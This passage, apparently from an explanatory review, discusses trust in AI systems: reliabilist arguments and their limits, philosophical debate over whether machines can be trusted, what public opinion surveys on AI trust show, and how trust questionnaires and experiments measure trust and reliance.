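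Reliabilists reply that reliability is always local and provisional. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors. Its American record was weak evidence that it would work in a Copenhagen hospital. This is a fair reply, but it means that a good track record does not justify trust indefinitely, and that someone must keep testing the system where people use it.

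Hatherley also doubts that "trust whichever is more reliable" settles a disagreement between a doctor and a machine. The machine may be more reliable across the whole population, while the doctor is more reliable with local patients or a particular disease. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other.

A reliable model's decisions can also seem unfair to individuals. Suppose 30 of every 100 loan applicants who score 540 would default. The bank may have good reason to refuse them all, but each of the 70 who would have repaid can complain that the bank judged her by what other people did. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) compares some beliefs based on a reliable model to beliefs based on purely statistical evidence, which many philosophers think are not knowledge.

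An explanation such as "Missed payments: minus 70 points" doesn't remove this complaint, because it also summarises how other borrowers behaved. Human loan officers generalise from past borrowers too. But an explanation gives the applicant something to contest, which the bank's overall record of correct predictions does not. She might show that the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name, or that she missed them while she was in hospital.

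Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Better predictions can't settle this choice between values. Véliz and colleagues point out that an algorithm that recommends treatments may already have such a choice built in, for example between a longer life and less pain, where neither the doctor nor the patient can see it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) puts the reliabilist position more modestly, saying that a system's reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to use its outputs when deciding what to do, reasons that other considerations can defeat.

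The theory is harder to apply to language models, because a chatbot that answers questions about tax, grief and chemistry has no single track record. Benk and Sokol, who doubt that calibration suits open-ended questions, also point out that an AI may change what its user wants. Someone who asks whether to take out a loan might come away wanting a bigger house and then judge the advice by that goal. An explanation wouldn't necessarily help her, because she would judge the reasons by the same goal.

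### Trusting the people who check

Most applicants will never examine a credit model or its test results. Jacovi and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic trust helps explain what applicants' trust could rest on. Intrinsic trust comes from observing how a model reasons, just as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respected studies. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about how the model behaves, which for a doctor may be a long record of correct diagnoses.

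Intrinsic trust requires a person to understand the model's real reasoning and find that it matches her own idea of good reasoning. The refused applicant could follow a simple points table line by line and still lack the expertise to know whether missed payments deserve 70 points. But she can recognise some bad reasons without any expertise. If the table deducted points for commas in her letter, she would know something was wrong. An explanation can therefore give a layperson good reason to distrust a model more easily than good reason to trust it.

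Extrinsic trust can rest on an expert's opinion, results from real use or test sets. It is warranted only if the evaluation is trustworthy, which for Jacovi and colleagues means that a model can pass only if it can do what it is trusted to do. For example, testing a lending model on salaried borrowers shows little about how it performs for self-employed borrowers. Fairness is even harder to test, because researchers define it in several ways and no system can satisfy all the definitions. A bank that says its model "passed a fairness test" should therefore specify which test it used.

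Public trust has to be mostly extrinsic, because people cannot monitor or refuse to deal with every system that affects them. Like Ho and Caals, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public trusts or distrusts a wider arrangement they call "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules and enforcement that govern the companies that build and use AI.

Knowles and Richards take their model from sociology. A patient trusts a stranger in a white coat partly because she assumes that hospitals employ real doctors and that someone punishes those who break the rules. Trust in an institution grows when its representatives visibly follow its rules and use its powers, and when those powers are subject to checks. Knowles and Richards conclude that public distrust of AI comes from a lack of regulation and has little to do with people's inability to understand it. Their proposal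 still includes explanation, but mainly for outside auditors. Companies would document their systems so that these auditors could examine them on the public's behalf.

This account of public trust is more realistic than one in which every citizen studies an explanation, but it is a theory and doesn't measure anyone's trust. Its weakness is that visible enforcement may reassure people even when it doesn't work. If a regulator quietly stopped inspecting credit models, public trust might not fall for years, though it would not be warranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test.

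The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not more trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, quotes her observation that deceivers can attract trust while trustworthy people can fail to get it. On this view, a campaign to raise trust in AI has no value in itself. Simply asking for trust can also backfire. *Before and beyond trust* cites care.data, an English programme for sharing patients' medical records, and argues that people who doubt that they have good reason to trust will withdraw if they can.

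### Can people trust a machine at all?

Ryan thinks that talk of trustworthy AI is a mistake from the start. He compares three accounts of trust:

- On the **rational** account, trust is a prediction that someone will do what we need, whatever their motive.
- On the **affective** account, we also expect them to act from goodwill towards us.
- On the **normative** account, we expect them to do what they ought to do, and hold them responsible if they don't.

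On the rational account, people can trust an AI system because they can be confident in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its errors. Ryan calls this reliance rather than trust, because AI has no goodwill and can't be held responsible, so it cannot betray anyone. He worries that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to think of it as human and diverts responsibility from the companies that make and use it.

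One reply appeals to ordinary language. People say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, and *Trustworthy AI* argues that anyone who thinks they are all mistaken has to explain why. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* offers the explanation that such talk is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use the machine.

Another reply is that a system can be trustworthy without goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* discusses Simion and Kelp's theory that being trustworthy means being strongly disposed to meet one's obligations. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, which depend on what its designers intended and what it has successfully done in the past. A diagnostic system that dependably does what it is for would then be trustworthy. This theory might count too many systems as trustworthy, since a system can dependably perform a function that harms the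 people it is used on.

The dispute makes less difference to the epistemic reading than it seems. Even if we accept Ryan's vocabulary and say that the loan officer merely relies on the score, we still need to know whether her confidence in it is justified, and the arguments about reasons and track records stay the same. Ryan's point about responsibility matters more. When a credit model wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank shouldn't be able to shift the blame to the model, because the bank chose to use it and has to correct the decision.

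### Trusting and checking

Atf and Lewis describe a tension between explanation and trust. An explanation encourages people to examine a decision critically, whereas full trust means not constantly doubting the system. If the loan officer trusted the system completely, she would have no use for the reasons behind its scores, so it is hard to say that she trusts it if she studies them every time.

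The conflict is real for a single decision, but it mostly disappears over time. The officer might study the reasons for her first hundred scores, learn where the model tends to go wrong, and afterwards check only unusual cases. Her early checking justifies her later trust. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust allows for this, since a person who is able to check can still choose not to.

People can also share the work of checking. An applicant may reasonably accept a score without examining it if she knows that competent auditors examine the model and that she can get an explanation when something looks wrong. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust empowerment", which gives people the information they need to decide how much to trust, from "trust enforcement", which shows them selected information to make them trust. An explanation can serve either purpose. A bank that publishes only the cases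 its model got right is practising enforcement, even if every explanation it gives is accurate.

Trust still conflicts with oversight for anyone whose job is to catch errors. Under European law, the person overseeing a high-risk system is expected to stay aware of automation bias. An officer who trusts the system's score so completely that she stops looking for mistakes is not doing that job, and members of the public don't check the score themselves because they rely on her to do it.

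## What do surveys show about public trust in AI?

Most people can't check AI systems themselves, so their trust depends partly on whether they think someone else is checking them properly. Polls are the main evidence of what people think. Their headline figures for trust in AI range from 18% to 58%, mostly because pollsters ask about different things. Polls can't show whether trust is warranted, because pollsters collect opinions about AI systems without testing the systems.

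### The main surveys

The largest study is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne. The university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, funded it. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each country's sample included at least 1,001 people and in most cases matched its adult population in age, gender and region. The researchers randomly assigned each person questions about AI in general, generative AI (such as chatbots), AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion.

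They then asked "How willing are you to trust AI?", or the same question about one of the three specific uses. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% unwilling and 19% neither. Willingness was highest for AI in healthcare, at 52%. It averaged 57% in emerging economies such as India and Nigeria, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey, the AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026. It asks people whether they agree with various statements, including that products and services using AI "make me nervous". According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, an average of 50% agreed across the 32 countries, and 62% agreed in Britain, where only 29% were excited about these products. These answers don't directly measure distrust, because people can be nervous about something they trust.

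The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a new question in the organisation's 2025 survey of trust in public institutions. People rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve each of six outcomes when using AI, such as cheaper services and fair treatment. The OECD counted 6 or more as confident. On average across member countries, 35% of people were confident about none of the six outcomes, and 22% were confident about five or six.

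Most of the polls from autumn 2026 are British, and most are gloomy. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September, after a week of public warnings about the technology. In October, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies. Opinion has moved more slowly than these headlines suggest. In a King's College London survey of 2,055 UK adults from June 2026, 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023.

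### One group of people, several headlines

Gillespie and colleagues' study shows how much depends on the question and on which answers the researchers count. The same people produced all the figures in this table:

| What the researchers asked about | Answers counted | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to trust AI | "Somewhat willing" or stronger | 46% trust AI |
| Willingness to trust AI | "Neither", or unwilling | 54% are wary of trusting AI |
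| Willingness to trust AI | Unwilling only | Only 35% refuse to trust AI |
| Whether AI is trustworthy | "Somewhat agree" or stronger | 58% call AI trustworthy |
| Acceptance of AI | "Moderately" or stronger | 72% accept AI |
| Acceptance of AI | "Highly" or "completely" | Only 33% firmly accept AI |

A journalist could therefore accurately report either that most people are wary of trusting AI or that most people find it trustworthy, because the two wordings measure different things. The question about willingness measures whether people would rely on an AI system's output or share information with it, while the question about trustworthiness measures what they think of the systems themselves. A loan applicant might believe that a credit model is accurate and still not want to give it her bank statements.

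The trustworthiness figure is an average of two judgements. 65% of respondents thought AI systems were technically able to give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound.

How the middle answer is counted matters just as much. For trust, Gillespie and colleagues grouped people who answered "neither willing nor unwilling" with those who were unwilling, which produced their headline figure of 54%. For acceptance, they grouped people who chose the middle option with those who accepted AI, because "moderately" expresses some acceptance while "neither" expresses no willingness. Much of the gap between 46% for trust and 72% for acceptance therefore comes from how the researchers grouped the middle answers, so the figures don't show that a quarter of people accept something they don't trust.

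### Trust in the technology, its makers or its regulators

"I don't trust AI" can mean that chatbots make mistakes, that technology companies are greedy or that the government isn't paying attention. Better polls measure these concerns separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together several surveys, including the 2025 edition of the Ipsos survey, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In the Ipsos survey, 55% of people trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly.

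Some polls measure only trust in the companies that make AI. For *The AI Trust Report* (2026), Morning Consult asked whether people trusted each AI brand "to do the right thing". Someone could answer "a lot" because they like the company's phones, and that answer would reveal little about whether they believe its chatbot.

Trust in regulators also varies with the wording of the question. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share in any country it surveyed. That same spring, the Pew Research Center found that 44% trusted it to regulate AI "effectively", while 47% did not. We can't attribute the whole 13-point difference to the wording, because the two organisations also used different samples and questionnaires. However, a person who thinks the government is competent but too close to the industry might say yes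 to "effectively" and no to "responsibly".

In the 25 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, people generally trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China. A median of 53% trusted the EU, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

The lowest figure for trust comes from a December 2025 YouGov survey, in which 18% of UK adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions. When YouGov asked British AI users about AI's output, 59% of those who used AI more than six times a week trusted the output at least somewhat. People can reasonably give both answers, since errors in AI-written text are easier to correct than a payment AI made by mistake.

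Academic researchers also often use "trust", "acceptance" and "attitude" interchangeably, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes. The papers used the word "trust" more than 100 times on average, although only about a tenth were specifically about it. Psychologists have developed and tested questionnaires that measure trust in a particular system, but a general poll usually has room for only one or two questions about trust.

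### Countries, samples and sponsors

Comparisons between countries need particular care. In the Melbourne study, more than half of people in Norway were willing to trust AI, and most had at least moderate confidence in their government to use it in the public interest. In the OECD's survey, however, Norway was among the countries where more than 40% of people had low confidence in government use of AI. The OECD asked how confident people were that this use would bring specific results, such as fair treatment and lower costs. People may find it easier to express moderate confidence in a government's good intentions than to expect it to deliver such results.

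People in different countries also use survey scales differently. In some countries people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, and in others they avoid the ends of a scale. These habits can create national differences that have nothing to do with AI, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between emerging and advanced economies. A habit of agreeing would raise reported optimism and worry alike, but in the Melbourne study, people in emerging economies were more likely to feel optimistic about AI (82% against 61%) and less likely to feel worried (56% against 64%).

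A more obvious weakness is that online surveys miss people who are rarely online, who are also unlikely to use AI. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian sample in the Melbourne study was more urban and better educated than the country, so the finding that 79% of Nigerians are willing to trust AI may not hold in villages. The problem seems smaller in Britain. Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) used a panel recruited by random sampling and found that 69% of adults used AI tools in December 2025. In YouGov's survey that month, 37% said they never used AI, so at most 63% did.

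Many of the organisations that pay for these surveys have a commercial interest in the results. Gillespie and colleagues, whose sponsor sells auditing and advice, found that 83% of people would be more willing to trust AI if organisations adopted safeguards such as monitoring, staff training and outside assurance. That finding could help the sponsor sell its services, but the university team ran the study independently, and assurance by an independent third party was the least popular safeguard on the list, at 74%. A sponsor is more likely to influence the choice of questions and headlines than to falsify numbers. For example, a firm that sells advice about trust benefits more from the headline "54% are wary" than from "only 35% are unwilling".

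### Do people expect oversight and openness?

Two of the six outcomes in the OECD's question, human oversight and transparency, bear on the argument that explanation and oversight produce trust. The survey found that 37% of people were confident that agencies would "maintain human oversight and final decision-making authority in critical areas", and 36% were not. Roughly a quarter gave the middle rating or did not know. The survey also found that 34% were confident there would be transparency about how and where governments use AI. More people expected AI to bring better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%).

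These answers concern what people expect to happen, so they don't show whether oversight would raise trust, but they do suggest that doubt could limit its effect. A government's promise that an official will review every benefits decision can reassure only people who believe it, and about as many people doubt that governments will keep humans in charge as believe they will. The wording also combines oversight with final authority, so a respondent who expected officials to keep only the authority would not know how to answer.

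Polls find much more agreement when they ask what people want. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% said that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. In November 2026, *Citizens want the benefits of AI* (Hale, 2026) covered a report on public services, which also found that people wanted more insight into how governments use AI. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 72% of UK adults said they would not trust AI to act for them without their approval.

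In the Melbourne study, 84% of people agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if humans could correct, override or challenge its output. The same share agreed about monitoring a system's accuracy, training staff to use it responsibly and having laws to govern it, and 86% agreed about a right to opt out of having their data used. These answers are limited evidence that oversight makes people trust AI, because it is easy to agree to a safeguard in a survey and people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds. Experiments that add a human decision-maker and measure the effect are better evidence. The study's list of eight safeguards did not include an explanation of the system's output.

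Support for human decision-makers is also lower in surveys that use a different question. In October and November 2024, NatCen, a British research institute, surveyed a panel recruited by random sampling. It found that 31% of adults preferred humans to make and explain decisions, and older people were more likely to say so. Many also wanted humans to stay accountable for decisions made with AI, especially in justice and welfare. This suggests that many people would accept the use of AI in decisions as long as a person is accountable for the result.

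Gillespie and colleagues also used a statistical model to test which beliefs go with trust in AI. People trusted AI more if they thought current laws and safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that develop and use it. This confidence in institutions had the strongest link to trust, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits and −0.08 for worrying about risks. The result fits Knowles and Richards' theory that the public trusts the rules and enforcement around AI more than the technology itself.

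These results call for caution because the data are correlations from a single survey, and people who already trust AI may assume that the rules are good. Also, one of the statements used to measure safeguards, that there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, is itself close to a statement of trust.

In the same survey, 83% of people were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% were aware of any, although the EU's AI Act had entered into force a few months earlier. If people trust AI because of laws they couldn't name, their trust is probably unwarranted.

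### Why people use what they say they distrust

Use of AI has grown while trust has fallen. In 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who use AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Meanwhile, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, the share who saw it as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. The team surveyed different people each time, so these figures show changes in the average but can't show how individuals' views changed. In autumn 2026, half of Britons used AI every week, even though YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* notes worries about privacy and trust.

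Part of the explanation may be that people use AI for one reason and distrust it for another. The Melbourne figures on technical ability and safety support this. A person who thinks chatbots are helpful but bad for society can, without contradiction, use one to write a cover letter and tell a pollster that she worries about AI.

The people who use AI and the people who distrust it are also partly different groups. In YouGov's December survey, 34% of UK adults used AI frequently and 37% never did. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, found that 56% of non-users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. This helps explain how distrust and heavy use can exist in the same country, but it doesn't explain why trust fell as use spread.

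Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people learned about AI's faults by using it. If so, the fall in trust might be healthy, because it would have brought people's trust closer to what the systems deserved. Another consulting firm, EY (2026), likewise reported that scepticism was often highest among the people who used AI most. In the YouGov survey of AI users, by contrast, 59% of the heaviest users trusted AI's output at least somewhat, compared with 24% of those who used it less than once a week.

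These findings may not conflict. EY asked about institutions, and found that 43% of people trusted companies and 41% trusted governments to manage AI-related data effectively. A heavy user could trust a chatbot's answers but distrust the company that stores her questions. The YouGov result doesn't prove that using AI makes people trust it more, since people who already trust AI are more likely to use it often. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using AI.

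Another explanation is that people feel they have no choice. In the King's College London survey, 70% of UK adults said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that half of employees feared being left behind if they didn't use it. Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* lists apathy and resignation among the reasons why some people are not concerned about these issues, so people who seem unworried in a poll do not necessarily trust AI. Still, 42% of people in the King's survey deliberately limited how much AI they used, so they must have had some choice.

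The first of these explanations probably accounts for most of the gap at any one time, because it requires only that people judge different uses separately, as they ordinarily do. The fall in trust since 2022 is harder to explain because experience with chatbots, pressure at work and alarming news all came at the same time.

The figures count against the premise that people adopt AI only if they trust it. In the Melbourne study, people who trusted AI more did tend to use it more (a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match), but a lack of trust was a minor reason for not using it at work. Among employees who never used it, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, and only 12% said that they did not trust them. The Tony Blair Institute found instead that lack of trust in AI's content was the most common barrier to adoption, at 38%. This may be because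 it asked about barriers to AI more generally, and people with no use for AI at work may never consider whether they trust it.

Distrust doesn't seem to make people careful. About two in three employees in the Melbourne study admitted relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. So a government that wanted people to rely on AI appropriately would learn little from a poll showing that trust had risen or fallen.

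### When people must choose between interpretability and accuracy

Polls that only ask whether people want explanations from AI don't show what they would give up to get them. Some researchers have asked about that trade-off. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 non-experts. Participants liked interpretable AI across a wide range of uses, whether the AI was more or less accurate and whether it acted alone or advised a human. They considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce. When they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first.

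People gave more mixed answers when they had longer to think. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), British researchers ran two citizens' juries, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems with different combinations of accuracy and explainability, in two healthcare and two non-healthcare scenarios. They preferred accuracy in the healthcare scenarios but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in the others.

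Jurors who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of decisions on individuals and society and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explainability said that it gave people a chance to learn and improve their prospects. A patient with a suspected stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis, and knowing how the software reached it won't help her recover. Someone refused a loan may be able to use an explanation when she applies again.

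Thirty-six jurors can't represent a country, and both studies predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they are better evidence about classifiers than about language models. Participants also received accuracy figures for each system, so those who preferred accuracy were choosing between numbers they had no reason to doubt. In real life, such figures may be wrong or out of date, and a readable model can help people notice, as in the asthma case.

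Lenders may not have to choose between accuracy and explainability if Rudin is right that interpretable models lose little accuracy on structured data with meaningful variables. If they do have to choose, and explanation is a right, majority opinion doesn't settle the matter, because an applicant the more accurate model wrongly refuses would still need an explanation.

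## How do questionnaires measure trust in a particular AI system?

A researcher studying one AI system can use a questionnaire to ask many more questions about trust than a pollster can, and check whether the answers are consistent. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires.

### How a trust scale works

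Because attitudes such as trust can't be observed directly, researchers write statements, called items, that people who trust a system should tend to agree with. People rate their agreement, often from 1 to 7, and the average rating is their trust score. Using several items reduces the influence of any single one. A loan officer might agree that her credit model is "reliable" only because the software never crashes, but she is unlikely to misread ten items in ways that all raise her score.

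Some items express distrust, such as "I am wary of the AI". Before averaging answers on a 7-point scale, researchers usually reverse the answers to these items by subtracting them from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6. Reverse-scored items help catch people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 7 to every item gets the maximum score if all the items are positive, but only 4 if half are reversed.

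Researchers then check internal consistency, meaning whether people who give high answers to one item also tend to give high answers to the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If all the items vary equally, the formula is

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7. But alpha rises with the number of items even if they are no more closely related. With an average correlation of 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84, so a long questionnaire can look consistent when its items have only a loose connection.

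Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested explanation software on 20 people and got a low alpha of 0.60 from four parts of a trust questionnaire. The parts covered familiarity, predictability, confidence and people's general tendency to trust. They said the result called for caution. The low alpha isn't surprising, since people can be very familiar with a system they don't trust.

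Researchers use factor analysis to check whether the items measure one attitude or two, which alpha can't show. It looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Researchers also have to check validity, or whether the scale measures trust at all. Twelve questions about how attractive the screen looks might have an excellent alpha without measuring trust. Scores on a valid trust scale should agree closely with other measures of trust and less closely with measures of something else, such as mood. People should also give a good system higher scores than a bad one.

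### The main scales

The most popular scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, measures trust in automation in general. McKnight and colleagues wrote a scale in 2002 to study whether consumers would do business with a website. Körber published the Trust in Automation questionnaire in 2018, and Hoffman and colleagues published a scale for explainable AI in 2023.

| Scale | Items | What they cover | Sample item |
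|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) | 12 | Trust (7 items) and distrust (5 items) | "I am confident in the system" |
| McKnight and colleagues (2002) | 10 in a recent version for AI | Beliefs about competence, honesty and good intentions; willingness to depend on the system | "I would characterise the AI system as honest" |
| Körber (2018) | 19 | Reliability, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, general tendency to trust, and trust in the system | "The developers are trustworthy" |
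| Hoffman and colleagues (2023) | 8 | Trust as a single attitude | "I am wary of the AI" (reversed) |

These scales don't all measure the same thing. Someone who admires a company's software but doubts its motives would give low ratings on Körber's questions about developers, whereas Hoffman's scale covers only the tool. McKnight's scales measure intention as well as attitude, because some items are about whether the person would act on the system's output. Two studies can therefore report conflicting results about "trust" only because they used different questionnaires.

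Researchers also change the scales they borrow, often by replacing "the system" with "the AI". They make such changes in more than half of publications, according to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, and they rarely check whether the new version still works.

### Is distrust more than low trust?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, because people's ratings of the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.95 to −0.96). If they were right, researchers can reverse-score the five distrust items and average all twelve without losing information.

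Scharowski and colleagues tested this on 1,485 US residents. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, and filled in the Jian scale after each. One system performed well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said that the sky was brown and that 50 was bigger than 5,000, while the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

The scale's items were internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust, and the average trust score was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. But trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70, and a model that treated them as two attitudes fitted the answers better than a model that treated them as one. Positive feelings were also linked much more strongly to higher trust (0.41) than to lower distrust (−0.17). The team recommends reporting separate trust and distrust scores and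 never combining them.

A combined score can make someone with hardly any opinion of an AI system look similar to someone who both trusts and distrusts it strongly. For example, a newcomer to chatbots might average 2 on both the trust items and the distrust items, because she has little reason for either yet. An experienced user who happily accepts a chatbot's poems but checks all its references might average 6 on both. Their combined scores would be 3.7 and 4.3, both near the middle of the scale.

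The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is weaker than the recommendation suggests. All the distrust items are worded negatively, and people sometimes misread or skim negative statements, which alone can make those items form a second group. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think theory supports two attitudes. Their two-attitude model also missed one of the main thresholds for a good fit. Reporting both scores still seems sensible, since anyone who prefers a single score can calculate it from them.

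Hoffman's scale has only one distrust item, and some researchers leave it out because the scale's internal consistency (how closely answers to its items correlate) is higher without it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) did this in an experiment with NASA researchers, reported in *PaperTrail*. But the distrust item is the only one that could reveal respondents who agree with every statement.

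### Order, wording and timing

The standard form of the Jian scale puts all five distrust items before the seven trust items. Critics suspect that this order biases scores upwards. A person who has just denied that a system is "deceptive" or "underhanded" may feel more favourable towards it when she rates its dependability. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling the items for each person.

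Words like "deceptive" and "honest" cause another problem, because they describe someone with motives. A loan officer asked whether a credit model is honest might choose the middle answer because the question makes no sense to her, take "honest" to mean "accurate", or judge the company that built the model. Two officers who trust the model equally could then get different scores. Ryan's objection that AI has no goodwill therefore matters for measurement, even for people who reject his conclusion that nobody can trust a machine. Körber's questionnaire avoids some of this confusion by asking about the developers directly.

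Some researchers write a single question of their own, such as "How much do you trust this system?" This is quick and causes little disruption in the middle of a task. But researchers can't calculate internal consistency from one item, and results are hard to compare if every team uses its own wording. The polls on trust in AI have the same weakness.

A questionnaire given at the end of a session does not record how trust changed during it. Suppose an officer begins the day with a trust score of 6, drops to 2 when the model makes an obvious mistake, and recovers to 4 after several good results. She finishes with the same score as a colleague who stayed at 4 all day, although only she has learned something about the model's faults.

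To track trust as it changes, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that updates an estimate of the user's trust during the conversation. They logged 144 steps over 15 sessions. However, about 85% of the estimate's weight is on whether the user accepts the chatbot's output, and only about 15% is on what the user reports. If a bank required its officers to follow a credit score, this method would count most of their obedience as trust.

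### Do people act on the trust they report?

Lee and See's account suggests only a loose link between trust and reliance. Two experiments from 2026 measured both.

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 native English speakers recruited online to imagine that their job was to publish fact-checks. Each person saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without repaying the energy used to build it. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty, and people could open the two documents it had used. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see explanations of the verdicts, explanations of the system's uncertainty, or no explanations. People had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. After the last claim, they filled in a ten-item version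 of McKnight's scales.

People who reported more trust followed the AI more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, about 64% of the people in the top half for trust would also be in the top half for following advice, compared with 50% if there were no link. Those who reported more trust were also less likely to say they had used the evidence (a correlation of −0.29).

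Even this moderate correlation may overstate how well the questionnaire measures trust. Four of its ten items are about whether the person would depend on the system or use its information, so the scale partly measures self-reported reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, relabels the same scores "subjective reliance". People also answered after making their decisions, and some may have inferred how much they trusted the AI from how often they had just followed it. The correlation therefore can't show that trust caused them to follow it.

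The published results are also inconsistent. Both versions report that trust correlated negatively with following advice within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures can't be right if the overall correlation is 0.425, because the groups barely differed in average trust. The negative figures may belong to the analysis of evidence use, since their average is also −0.29. The main result deserves some caution until this is resolved.

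Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether an interface that shows the evidence for each claim changes people's trust and reliance. NASA researchers edited drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. In one task they improved a comparison of the papers, and in the other they strengthened a defence of one paper against likely criticism. They could ask the model questions about the papers as they worked.

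Each participant used one interface for the first task and the other for the second, in random order. The ordinary interface linked sentences in the model's answers to passages in the papers. The new one, PaperTrail, split each answer into claims, showed the evidence for them, and flagged unsupported claims and relevant points the answer had left out. Thirty-eight people took part, but the team analysed data from only 26, after excluding those who barely engaged with the task, typed gibberish or struggled with slow software.

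Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). Reliance, measured by how much of the draft's wording people kept, hardly changed. It averaged 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail (p = 0.313), where 1 means no significant edits. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its draft (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

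PaperTrail may still have affected reliance. A study of 26 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and the true correlation with PaperTrail could plausibly be as high as 0.4. The measure of reliance is also crude, because someone who checks every sentence and finds no mistakes gets the same score as someone who checks none.

Time pressure probably also played a part. The team advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to answer a question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Lee and See had this kind of situation in mind, where a person's trust falls but she has no time to act on her doubts.

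Some of the fall in trust may also reflect annoyance with PaperTrail's cluttered screen rather than distrust of the language model. People found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary interface (4.48 against 5.05), and those who rated an interface less usable also tended to report less trust, with correlations above 0.7 for both interfaces. The team told participants to rate only the model but concedes that participants may not have separated it from the interface.

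### What a trust score can establish

A good questionnaire can show whether one group reports more trust than another, or whether trust falls after a system changes, as long as everyone answers the same items. It can also help explain behaviour. If loan officers ignore a credit model but report high trust in it, the cause may be the bank's rules or a heavy workload, and a better explanation of the model probably wouldn't help.

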